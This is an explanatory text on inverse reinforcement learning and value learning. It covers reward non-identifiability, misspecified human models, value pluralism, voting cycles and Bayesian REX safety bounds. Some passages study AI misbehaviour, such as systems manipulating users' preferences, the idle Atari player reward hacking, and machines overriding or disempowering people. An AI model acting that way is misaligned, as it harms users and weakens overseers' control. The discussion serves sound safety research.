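Even a robot that accepts that it doesn't know what a person values can't fully guard against choosing badly. Suppose it must clean one of two rooms. Cleaning the room the person prefers scores +1 and cleaning the other scores −1, but the robot doesn't know which room she prefers. The wrong choice loses 2 points compared with the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average whichever room she prefers, and any other rule does worse in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, for every policy the robot could follow, some reward function makes it lose at least half of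 the largest possible loss.

Opposite reward functions can fit a person's behaviour even when the person is perfectly sensible. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, though Bob has been betting as if he had it. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks Bob probably doesn't have that hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his betting has convinced her that he does have it. In everyday cases, the confusion is usually between a preference and a false belief. The forum post *Data for IRL* describes someone who takes a longer route because they don't know about a shortcut, and a machine that infers they must like something along the way.

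### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Every explanation that fits has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.

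The indifferent explanation is barely longer than that minimum, because it needs only the program for her behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward. In another very short explanation, she gets 1 point for whatever she would do in each situation and 0 for everything else, so she wants exactly what she does and has never made a mistake. Turning a rational explanation into an anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so we can't use simplicity to choose between R and −R.

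The explanation we would accept is probably longer than the indifferent one, because it has to include details such as how far irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why that influence is stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's starting probability. An explanation 100 bits longer therefore starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and the data can never correct this because both explanations fit it perfectly.

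Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person over time. This suggests that any particular judgement contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The length of an explanation also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew the right explanation.

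Yet people guess each other's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. They call these assumptions *normative*, because observation alone can't supply them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out inferring preferences successfully, but it means that a designer has to supply some assumptions of this kind.

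The assumptions also have to cover behaviour that the machine has caused. A system that shows people manipulative adverts may infer from their purchases that they love the products. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest treating an action as an override of someone's preferences if it leads them to behave in ways that score badly on their own reward function. But a system can apply this test only once it has a good estimate of that reward function.

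### How wrong the model of a person can be

Any simple assumption about how people choose will be partly false, so designers need to know which errors do damage. Mistaking an ordinary owner for a teacher is only one possible error. Skalse and Abate first studied the question in general in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and their 2024 article gives the exact conditions under which errors do damage in the common models.

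A robot that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption, but one that uses the Boltzmann model can tolerate some. If the robot only needs to find the best policy, the person can depart from the model in any way, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. The robot can therefore learn from someone who is careless with the remote control, but not from someone whose systematic bias makes a worse action her usual choice.

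If the robot must rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the value of β. A wrong β can make the robot overconfident after a few observations, but with unlimited data it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking.

Errors about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to results, are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are exactly reversed. They prove that either kind of error, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

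The reason is similar to the one in the mopping example. Suppose two people behave identically given their real discount factor, but their reward functions are opposites when evaluated with the slightly different factor used by the machine. Because their behaviour is the same, the machine infers the same reward function for both. The two true reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, so the inferred one must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

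Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. With β = 1, someone who prefers the kitchen by 0.01 points goes there 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference goes there 49.75% of the time. This problem is less alarming, because it concerns people who hardly care either way, and Skalse and Abate suggest that designers could reasonably exclude such weak preferences.

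The problem with discounting is harder to dismiss, because the standard model of it doesn't fit people well. Psychologists find that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of about 1/(1 + kt), where k measures their impatience. This can make them change their minds. In an example from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a gym membership costs 1 point, exercising in the next step costs 16, and the benefits a step later are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

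−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so she buys the membership. Once she has it, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A machine that assumes ordinary exponential discounting, which never produces such reversals, has to conclude that she slipped up or that she enjoys paying for memberships.

Telling the machine that she discounts hyperbolically isn't enough. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally contains too little information to identify the best policy. It isn't even clear what the best policy would be, since her answer would change after she bought the membership.

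*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Under certain conditions, making the model of the person more accurate steadily improves the inferred reward, and in simulations with various biases, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, that a single reward function fits the data best, is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, because tiny rewards of opposite sign count as close even though they lead to opposite behaviour.

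The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that no general guarantee exists, while the simulations suggest that inference may still work well in typical cases. Good typical performance may be enough for a robot that chooses which room to vacuum, but it is less reassuring for a system whose rare errors would be very harmful.

### What designers can add to behaviour

The most common addition is an assumption that people are roughly rational. Suppose the robot starts out 99% sure that its owner tends to pick what she wants and 1% sure that she tends to pick the opposite, with no idea which room she prefers. However often she steers left, its probability that she wants the kitchen clean can never exceed the 99% it started with for her rationality, because an anti-rational owner who wanted the living room clean would behave identically. If the robot had started out only 50%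 sure that she was rational, its probability that she wants the kitchen clean would stay at 50% however many choices it observed.

A robot can keep a probability distribution over explanations of a person's behaviour instead of choosing one. It can then recognise its uncertainty and ask her what she wants, or hold back. But the distribution doesn't add the missing information about what she values. If the reward functions R and −R are equally likely, their average is zero, and a robot that maximises the average reward has no reason to do anything for her.

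Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated how long the task would take, which is a well-known bias. If a machine instead attributes the missed deadline to a preference for immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

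Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the planning of simulated people in a navigation task. Some of these people gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's reward was known for some initial tasks, or that the person was close to optimal, which the machine used as its starting point.

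Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned so inaccurately that its errors usually outweighed the benefit of modelling the person better. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. Their negative result is partly due to the neural networks available in 2019. A better network could change it but would still need the extra assumptions.

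Knowing a person's bias can make it easier to infer what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards close to a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist risks going for the reward they prefer. A machine that models the person as an optimist can infer this preference, while one that models them as rational may also conclude that they don't mind falling into holes.

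Designers can also collect better evidence. People demonstrating a task often neglect some aspects of it, so the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for more demonstrations that focus on those aspects. It then combines the two sets, treating the original demonstrations as less reliable evidence about those aspects.

Another option is to compare several people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator does reasonably well. If one cleaner is good at floors and another at windows, this rules out any reward function under which either does badly, even though neither cleaner is best at everything. The method doesn't need a detailed model of their mistakes, but it still assumes a limit on how badly each of them does. It also can't rule out a constant reward function, because nobody can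 do badly under it.

### What a copier inherits

A machine that only copies behaviour doesn't need to separate values from mistakes. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations all predict the same actions, and it only has to learn the actions. It therefore can't mistake −R for R and do the opposite of what its owner wants. Similarly, Skalse and Abate note that when an imitator uses IRL internally, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the person's real intentions, as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour.

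Copying can work even while the person is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. In the simplest case, where the situation never changes, a machine can treat her last choice as her favourite. Its total loss is then at most the limit on hers plus the most that can be lost in one step.

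But no method can reliably learn her full reward function from this behaviour. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never show whether she prefers comedies to westerns, so a copier can't tell which to choose when the thrillers run out. Inference does better if she keeps making Boltzmann-rational choices, because how often she picks each other genre then shows how much she likes it.

A machine that copies people's behaviour also copies their mistakes. A faithful copy of the gym customer buys a membership and doesn't use it, and a copy of the student misses the deadline. The owner might tell the robot to leave out her mistakes, but the recordings don't show which actions were mistakes.

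Copying can also multiply a person's mistakes. If an owner leaves the stove on once a year and 10,000 households each use a robot that copies her perfectly, those robots will together leave a stove on about 27 times a day.

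## The objection that human values are not one reward function

Unlimited evidence about a person and a correct model of how she chooses would help only if a reward function can describe what she wants. Most researchers assume it can. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A reward function also gives every outcome a number, which assumes that for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

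### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a choice that doesn't fit a single reward function. Someone must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two options because freedom and security are good in such different ways. This differs from finding them equally good, because then an extra €100 for moving would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite empirical studies showing that people have such gaps.

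One reply is that a rational person can't have gaps in her preferences, because they would leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she can't rank staying against emigrating, and would accept either in place of the other. She gives up staying for emigrating, then gives up emigrating for staying with €100 less. Both swaps seemed acceptable, but she is now worse off than when she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap and could keep her gap.

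*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that no common measure ranks values such as liberty, equality and mercy. If Berlin is right, the true reward function that IRL is meant to find doesn't exist. Engineers can respond by keeping a separate score for each value and discarding an option only if another scores higher on at least one value and no lower on the others. Spizzirri objects that the machine still has to pick one of the remaining options, which takes hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time.

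People face the same difficulty, since the would-be emigrant must also eventually choose. A machine could therefore still act sensibly even if the objection is right, but it shouldn't treat its choice as the best one. It could often let her decide. Spizzirri thinks that asking people doesn't scale, which is a serious problem for a system that weighs free expression against safety in every post on a website, but a much smaller one for a decision to emigrate.

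### Preferences that change, sometimes because of the machine

The assistance game keeps θ fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), including Russell and Dragan, who helped devise the assistance game, drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't clear which request it should follow. If training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. In that case, Alice ends up content with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

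A second example puts numbers on the problem. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0 and that each step counts according to his preferences at the time. Three steps of conspiracy theories are then worth

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

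so the system converts him. Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would go on showing him conspiracy theories and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the machine often does nothing. Mathematics can't determine which preferences should count, because the same numbers could describe either undesirable influence or a change that people would welcome, such as coming to love a sport after being coaxed into it.

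A machine's conduct can even change what a value means. In an example from Spizzirri, developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it takes important actions, and at that time consent means explicit approval. The assistant then builds rapport with its users, who approve things they would otherwise have refused. It still follows the rule, but their approval no longer protects them as it once did. Spizzirri argues that such problems arise when developers stop revising a specification, and that regular retraining is only a partial remedy because the machine pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people. Nobody has shown that this would work, and Spizzirri accepts that the values might drift or someone might manipulate them.

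### What people want and what they ought to want

Spizzirri also appeals to David Hume's point that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. Even if a machine could infer with certainty from an angry man's behaviour that he wanted revenge, it would still need some other reason to help him or to refuse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base that reason on the machine's role. They would align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which might talk the man out of his plan and would respect other people's interests. It would also help the would-be emigrant understand her options without trying to steer her. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate these standards, though those people may disagree.

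### Three flatmates and a cycle

Suppose that three flatmates share a vacuum robot, which can run in the morning (A), the afternoon (B) or the evening (C). They rank the times as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Clara | C | A | B |

Anna and Clara prefer A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Clara prefer C to A. A reward function that agreed with all three majorities would need

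R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A),

which is impossible. This pattern is called a *Condorcet cycle*.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. With three people, three options and all rankings equally likely, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 5.6%. As the number of options grows, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even if some options are more popular than others. The chance that any option beats all the others approaches zero. These probabilities assume that people's rankings vary at random, which isn't true for some questions. For example, no cycle can arise if each flatmate wants the thermostat as close as possible to their own ideal temperature.

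Liu and colleagues discuss an alternative called Nash learning, which uses no reward function. It trains two models against each other, each to give answers that people prefer to the other's. For the flatmates, the solution is to pick each time of day with probability one third. Any fixed time would lose to another by two votes to one, but this lottery wins half the votes on average against each of them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes a related point: a policy that always gives the same answer can't reflect a lack of consensus.

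The cycle rules out a reward function that follows majority votes, but designers could add up the flatmates' individual reward functions instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports this. Suppose that the people and the machine all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers whatever they all prefer. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

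U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

If each flatmate gives 1 point to their first choice, half a point to the second and none to the third, every time of day scores 1.5. If Ben's weight is doubled because he works nights, the afternoon wins with 2.5 points, ahead of the evening with 2 and the morning with 1.5. The weights can't be inferred from the flatmates' behaviour, because doubling all of Ben's scores doesn't change which choices are best for him, so somebody has to decide how much each person counts. The theorem also assumes that everyone can rank every pair of options, so it doesn't cover people with preferential gaps.

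### Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives

One person's moral principles can form a cycle too. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. One theorem, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four principles. Made-up welfare scores, where anything above 0 is a life worth living, show how three of them lead from one world to the next:

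| World | Population | Why it is no worse than the world before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 people at 100 | |
| 2 | The same 100 people at 101, and a million more at 1 | Everyone already there gains, and the new lives are worth living |
| 3 | All 1,000,100 people at 2 | With enough people at the bottom, an equal world somewhere in between is at least as good |
| 4 | All 1,000,100 people at 3 | Everyone is better off, so it is better |

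World 4 must therefore be better than World 1. But the fourth principle is that some population with very good lives, say World 1, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. No complete ranking of the four worlds can satisfy all four principles.

Few machines choose between populations, but Eckersley points out that a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already makes trade-offs between longevity, quality of life and fertility. Learning from people, as in CIRL, doesn't solve the problem, because human supervisors hold these principles and will apply them when they compare outcomes. A machine that turns their judgements into a complete ranking therefore has to violate at least one of them.

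Eckersley proposes leaving the objective uncertain, in one of two ways. The first is a *partial order*, which lets the machine treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two comparisons in any such cycle must stay open. If only the comparison between Worlds 1 and 4 were left open, the other three would still imply that World 4 is better.

The second way is to give each complete ranking a probability. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 100%, and the highest of these probabilities must be at least 25%. For a cycle of n principles, it must be at least 1/n.

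The machine also needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty. In an assistance game, a robot that can learn nothing more acts on the mean of its belief about θ. That mean gives a complete ranking, so the same theorem applies. One of Eckersley's suggested rules avoids this by having the machine take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

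Some philosophers would avoid the cycle by giving up one of the principles and accepting that World 4 is better. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while people disagree so much about it. He also conjectures that a powerful machine that is certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, while an uncertain one will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either claim, and the off-switch game casts doubt on the second because even an uncertain machine can have a reason to override people.

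### What a reward function can still do

Defenders of reward functions can accept much of this criticism, because θ can describe more than tastes. Carroll and colleagues let it cover everything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions, and it could also include concern for the neighbours. Some apparent gaps come from leaving information out of the state. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a reward function can't reward keeping a promise if the state doesn't record that someone made one, but a designer can add that record.

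A robot can also assign probabilities to different moral views. Suppose it gives 70% to a view on which filming guests does 1 point of harm and 30% to a view on which it does 20. The expected harm is 6.7 points, so the robot won't leave the camera on for a benefit of 3, even though the more probable view would allow it. This calculation requires a common scale for the two views, and critics doubt that one exists. Spizzirri adds that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about *which* reward function a person has, but not about *whether* she has one.

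The best answer to Spizzirri is that a reward function can guide a machine well enough in a limited task without being a theory of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. The dispute is about systems with a much wider scope, such as an assistant that helps someone run her life for years. A reward function is most likely to fail there, because she will face hard choices and her preferences will change.

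### Learning several values and their weights

Researchers can also make the trade-offs visible by learning a separate reward function for each named value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first train a neural network to learn these functions from pairs of action sequences, labelled with how much better one of them serves a given value. They then use IRL to look for the weights on those values that best explain a particular agent's behaviour.

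In one example, a driver chooses between two routes. The first scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the second scores −2.1 and −1.2. She gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the first route totals −5.6 and the second −5.4. She therefore takes the slower, greener route, even though efficiency matters more to her.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance *professionalism*, which means following good practice, against *proximity*, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk to themselves. In the other, drivers on a map based on Shanghai's roads weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Some of the results were:

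| Agent | True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% |
| Driver (same values) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It also reproduced the drivers' routes, but it wrongly inferred that the last driver cared about sustainability. Cars in the simulation tend to use less fuel on faster roads, so different weights can explain the same routes. The error is harmless on this map, but it could lead to the wrong route if electric cars broke the link between speed and fuel.

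These conditions were favourable because the agents were simulated and chose according to fixed weights, and the second stage used their exact policies instead of a limited set of recorded runs. The method also assumes that everyone understands each value in the same way. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps that assumption but learns separate weights and a separate policy for each group of people with similar preferences. This avoids forcing everyone into one ranking, but each group still trades its values at a fixed rate, and the method would assign weights even to someone with a preferential gap.

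### Whom to imitate

A pure imitator doesn't need a statement of values or a ranking, so the cycle causes it no trouble. If the three flatmates start the robot equally often, each at their favourite time, the imitator will run it a third of the time in the morning, a third in the afternoon and a third in the evening. An imitator also gains no reward from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although it may do so if its demonstrators tended to win people over.

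But designers still choose whose behaviour to record, how much of it and from what period. If Ben does most of the cleaning, the robot will mostly clean when Ben does. A system that copies Alice's choices during her diet will order different food from one that copies her later choices. The designers' choices can also reproduce past injustice. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where systems learn from biased arrest records and the communities most affected have the least power to correct them.

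A system that copied people in the would-be emigrant's position would send her abroad about as often as they went, while one that copied a good adviser would explain the options and leave the decision to her. The designer can't learn from the recordings which of the two to build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that imitating human moral judgement may be enough for most everyday situations, but they doubt it will be enough for questions far from past human experience, where people could check the machine's answers only against their own fallible judgement.

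## Imitation with a bound on how badly it can go: Bayesian REX

A designer who chooses good people for a system to imitate still doesn't know how badly the resulting policy might behave. A vacuum robot that copies a careful owner may still do damage in a room she never cleaned. Researchers in safe imitation learning try to limit this risk but have no general agreement on what makes an imitator safe, as Ahmed, Akash and Begum point out in *To Do or Not to Do* (2026). Spilling a liquid, for example, is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

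### Four meanings of "safe"

In some work, "safe" means that the robot respects constraints, such as staying out of a forbidden area. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) trained a simulated drone to copy an expert that flies in a circle, part of which lies beside an unsafe region. An ordinary imitator strayed into the region even when nothing disturbed its flight. Their method penalizes the policy during training whenever its predicted next position, plus a safety margin, would cross the boundary. The resulting policy follows the expert closely for part of the circle but leaves the expert's path near the unsafe region. They chose the size of the margin empirically, so the evidence for safety comes from the simulations rather than from a proof.

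The designers of the drone had to write down which region was unsafe. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) deals with constraints that nobody has written down. The learner gets a reward for doing the task and sees demonstrations by someone who follows the constraints. Training keeps its choices close to the demonstrator's, so the learner should break the constraints about as rarely as the demonstrator does.

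Another aim is to match the demonstrator's worst cases as well as the average. Suppose one cleaner earns 10 points on every run, while another earns 11 points on 99 runs out of 100 and loses 89 on the other because it floods the kitchen. Both average 10 points, but the second cleaner's worst run is much worse. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) describes a method by Lacotte and colleagues that trains an imitator to match the demonstrator's *tail risk*, which measures how bad the worst runs are.

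A robot can also hand over control in unfamiliar situations, as SafeDAgger does. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a system for chemistry laboratories, trains several imitators and switches to a rule-based backup controller when their proposed actions differ too much. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a person steers the robot and then hands control back.

Ahmed, Akash and Begum try to keep the robot out of unfamiliar situations. When a robot arm is about to leave the region where its camera can see the goal and has a view similar to those in the demonstrations, their controller corrects it. On a real arm that sorted candy, this raised the success rate from 50–70% to 82–87%. They call this an *execution guarantee*, but it concerns success at the task rather than harm, so an arm that knocked over a glass on its way to the candy would still count as successful.

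The fourth meaning is a bound on performance, a number that the policy's value is very unlikely to fall below. Calculating this bound requires some estimate of what the person wants, so this approach needs a reward function again.

### A bound without any rewards to measure

If a designer knew the reward function, she could run the policy a few hundred times and average its scores. In imitation learning, nobody observes the rewards. Brown and colleagues therefore look for a lower bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence. Let R* be the demonstrator's true reward function, V(π, R*) the value of a policy π under it, D the demonstrations, and δ the chance of error that the designer accepts. The task is to calculate from D a number L such that

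P(V(π, R*) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 5%, the policy should be worth at least L with 95% probability. This applies to any policy, including a clone of the demonstrator, another company's program, or a policy that someone suspects of cheating.

Bayesian IRL could in principle supply such a bound, but in an Atari video game, finding the optimal behaviour for one candidate reward function takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor. Doing this for 100,000 candidates would take over a century. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) generates 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on an ordinary laptop.

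### From rankings to reward functions

The method is faster because it uses a different kind of evidence. As well as collecting demonstrations, the designer has someone compare them in pairs and say which is better. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs. Bayesian REX interprets the answers with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If R(i) is the total reward of run i, then

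P(j is preferred to i | R) = exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))).

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to two options. Unlike the formula in Bayesian IRL, it contains no Q-values, so the computer only has to add up the rewards along runs it already has, without working out the best behaviour. Bad demonstrations become useful too, because a low-ranked run shows what to avoid.

Adding up the rewards would still be slow if a large neural network had to reprocess every frame of every run for each candidate. Brown and colleagues therefore train a network once to turn the game's images into 64 features. It learns to reconstruct the image from the features and to predict which action the player took between two moments, what happens next, how much time separates two moments, and which of two runs ranks higher. They then freeze the network, so the features no longer change.

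A candidate reward function is now just a list w of 64 feature weights, as in the navigation experiment, so the total reward of a run is

R(i) = w · Φᵢ,

where Φᵢ lists the run's feature totals. The computer calculates these totals once. After that, scoring all twelve demonstrations under a new candidate takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

The candidates come from a random walk called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The walk starts from random weights. At each step, it changes the weights slightly and rescales the weight vector to length 1. If the new weights make the rankings more likely, the walk moves to them. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one, and stays where it is if it doesn't move. Over many steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability, so the visited weights approximate the robot's belief about the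 reward function.

Rankings are sometimes worse evidence than perfect demonstrations. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with Bayesian IRL on small grids, where Bayesian IRL is feasible. With 20 demonstrations each, Bayesian REX had an average loss of 0.006 using ranked random runs, slightly lower than Bayesian IRL's 0.009 using perfect ones. With only two demonstrations each, Bayesian REX's loss was 1.78 and Bayesian IRL's was 0.04, because two ranked runs provide just one comparison. Bayesian IRL also did better when the only demonstrations were perfect ones and Bayesian REX had to compare them with random behaviour.

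### Reading off the bound

To evaluate a policy, the designer runs it repeatedly and averages its feature totals. Brown and colleagues used 100 runs. Multiplying these averages by each sampled list of weights gives the policy's value under each candidate reward function. The computer sorts the 100,000 values and takes the 5,000th lowest, which is 5% of the way up. Statisticians call this quantile the *value at risk*.

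Suppose a vacuum robot has two features, the number of patches it cleans and the number of minutes it runs. An honest policy cleans 10 patches in 20 minutes. An idle one sits in the hall with its motor on for 1,000 minutes. The random walk has produced three sets of weights, which keep their original scale here for simplicity:

| Weight per patch, per minute | Value of the honest policy | Value of the idle policy |
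|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 12 | 200 |
| 0.95, −0.1 | 7.5 | −100 |
| **Mean** | **10.2** | **66.7** |
| **Worst case** | **7.5** | **−100** |

A robot that maximised the mean would sit in the hall, but one that maximised the worst case, which stands in for the 5% quantile in such a small sample, would choose the honest policy.

The demonstrations leave room for this mistake because they provide so little information about the value of a minute. Suppose the owner ranked a run with 10 patches in 20 minutes above one with 5 patches in 15 minutes. With β = 1, the three sets of weights give her answer probabilities of 99.3%, 99.3% and 98.6%, so her answer hardly helps to choose between them. The two runs differ by only five minutes, so whether a minute is worth slightly more or slightly less than nothing has little effect on the comparison. Over 1,000 minutes that small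 value adds up, and its sign determines whether a policy that cleans nothing gets a positive or negative total reward.

### Five Atari games

Brown and colleagues first tested whether the inferred rewards were good enough to learn from. For each of five Atari games, they used 12 demonstrations from a partly trained program and ranked them by the true score, which they hid from the learner. They then trained new players, some on the mean of the sampled reward functions and others on the most probable one.

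The table compares these players with the best demonstration and with two other methods. T-REX uses the same ranked demonstrations but infers only one reward function. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a player to match the demonstrator's behaviour. It can't use rankings, so it received 10 demonstrations about as good as the best of the 12. Each method's score is an average over 30 games.

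| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both versions of Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game, though the version using the most probable reward did so only narrowly in Seaquest. They could beat the demonstrations because the rankings show which changes improve a run, and the new player can take those changes further. A method that aims only to match its demonstrator doesn't train the player to do better. With the mean reward, Bayesian REX also beat T-REX in three of the five games.

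The weak result is Enduro, a racing game, where the most probable reward function led to a score of 135. The mean reward function did much better but still scored below T-REX. When the network learned its features from the rankings alone, both reward functions led to scores between 470 and 480, so the additional training tasks apparently made the most probable reward function less reliable in this game. A designer couldn't have discovered this from the demonstrations without the true score.

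### Catching a policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues next tested the bounds in Beam Rider, a shooting game. They evaluated four players at successive stages of training, A to D, and an idle player that never pressed a button. The predicted values are on the scale of the inferred rewards, not in game points.

| Player | Predicted mean | 5% bound | True score | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
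| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle player survives until the emulator stops the game. Better players also tend to survive longer, so many reward functions that fit the rankings give a small positive reward for every step. Over nearly 100,000 steps, these rewards add up to the highest mean in the table. The bound reveals the problem because other reward functions that fit the rankings give a small negative reward for every step. Exploiting a badly specified reward in this way is called *reward hacking*. Russell and Norvig's dirt-dumping vacuum robot is another example.

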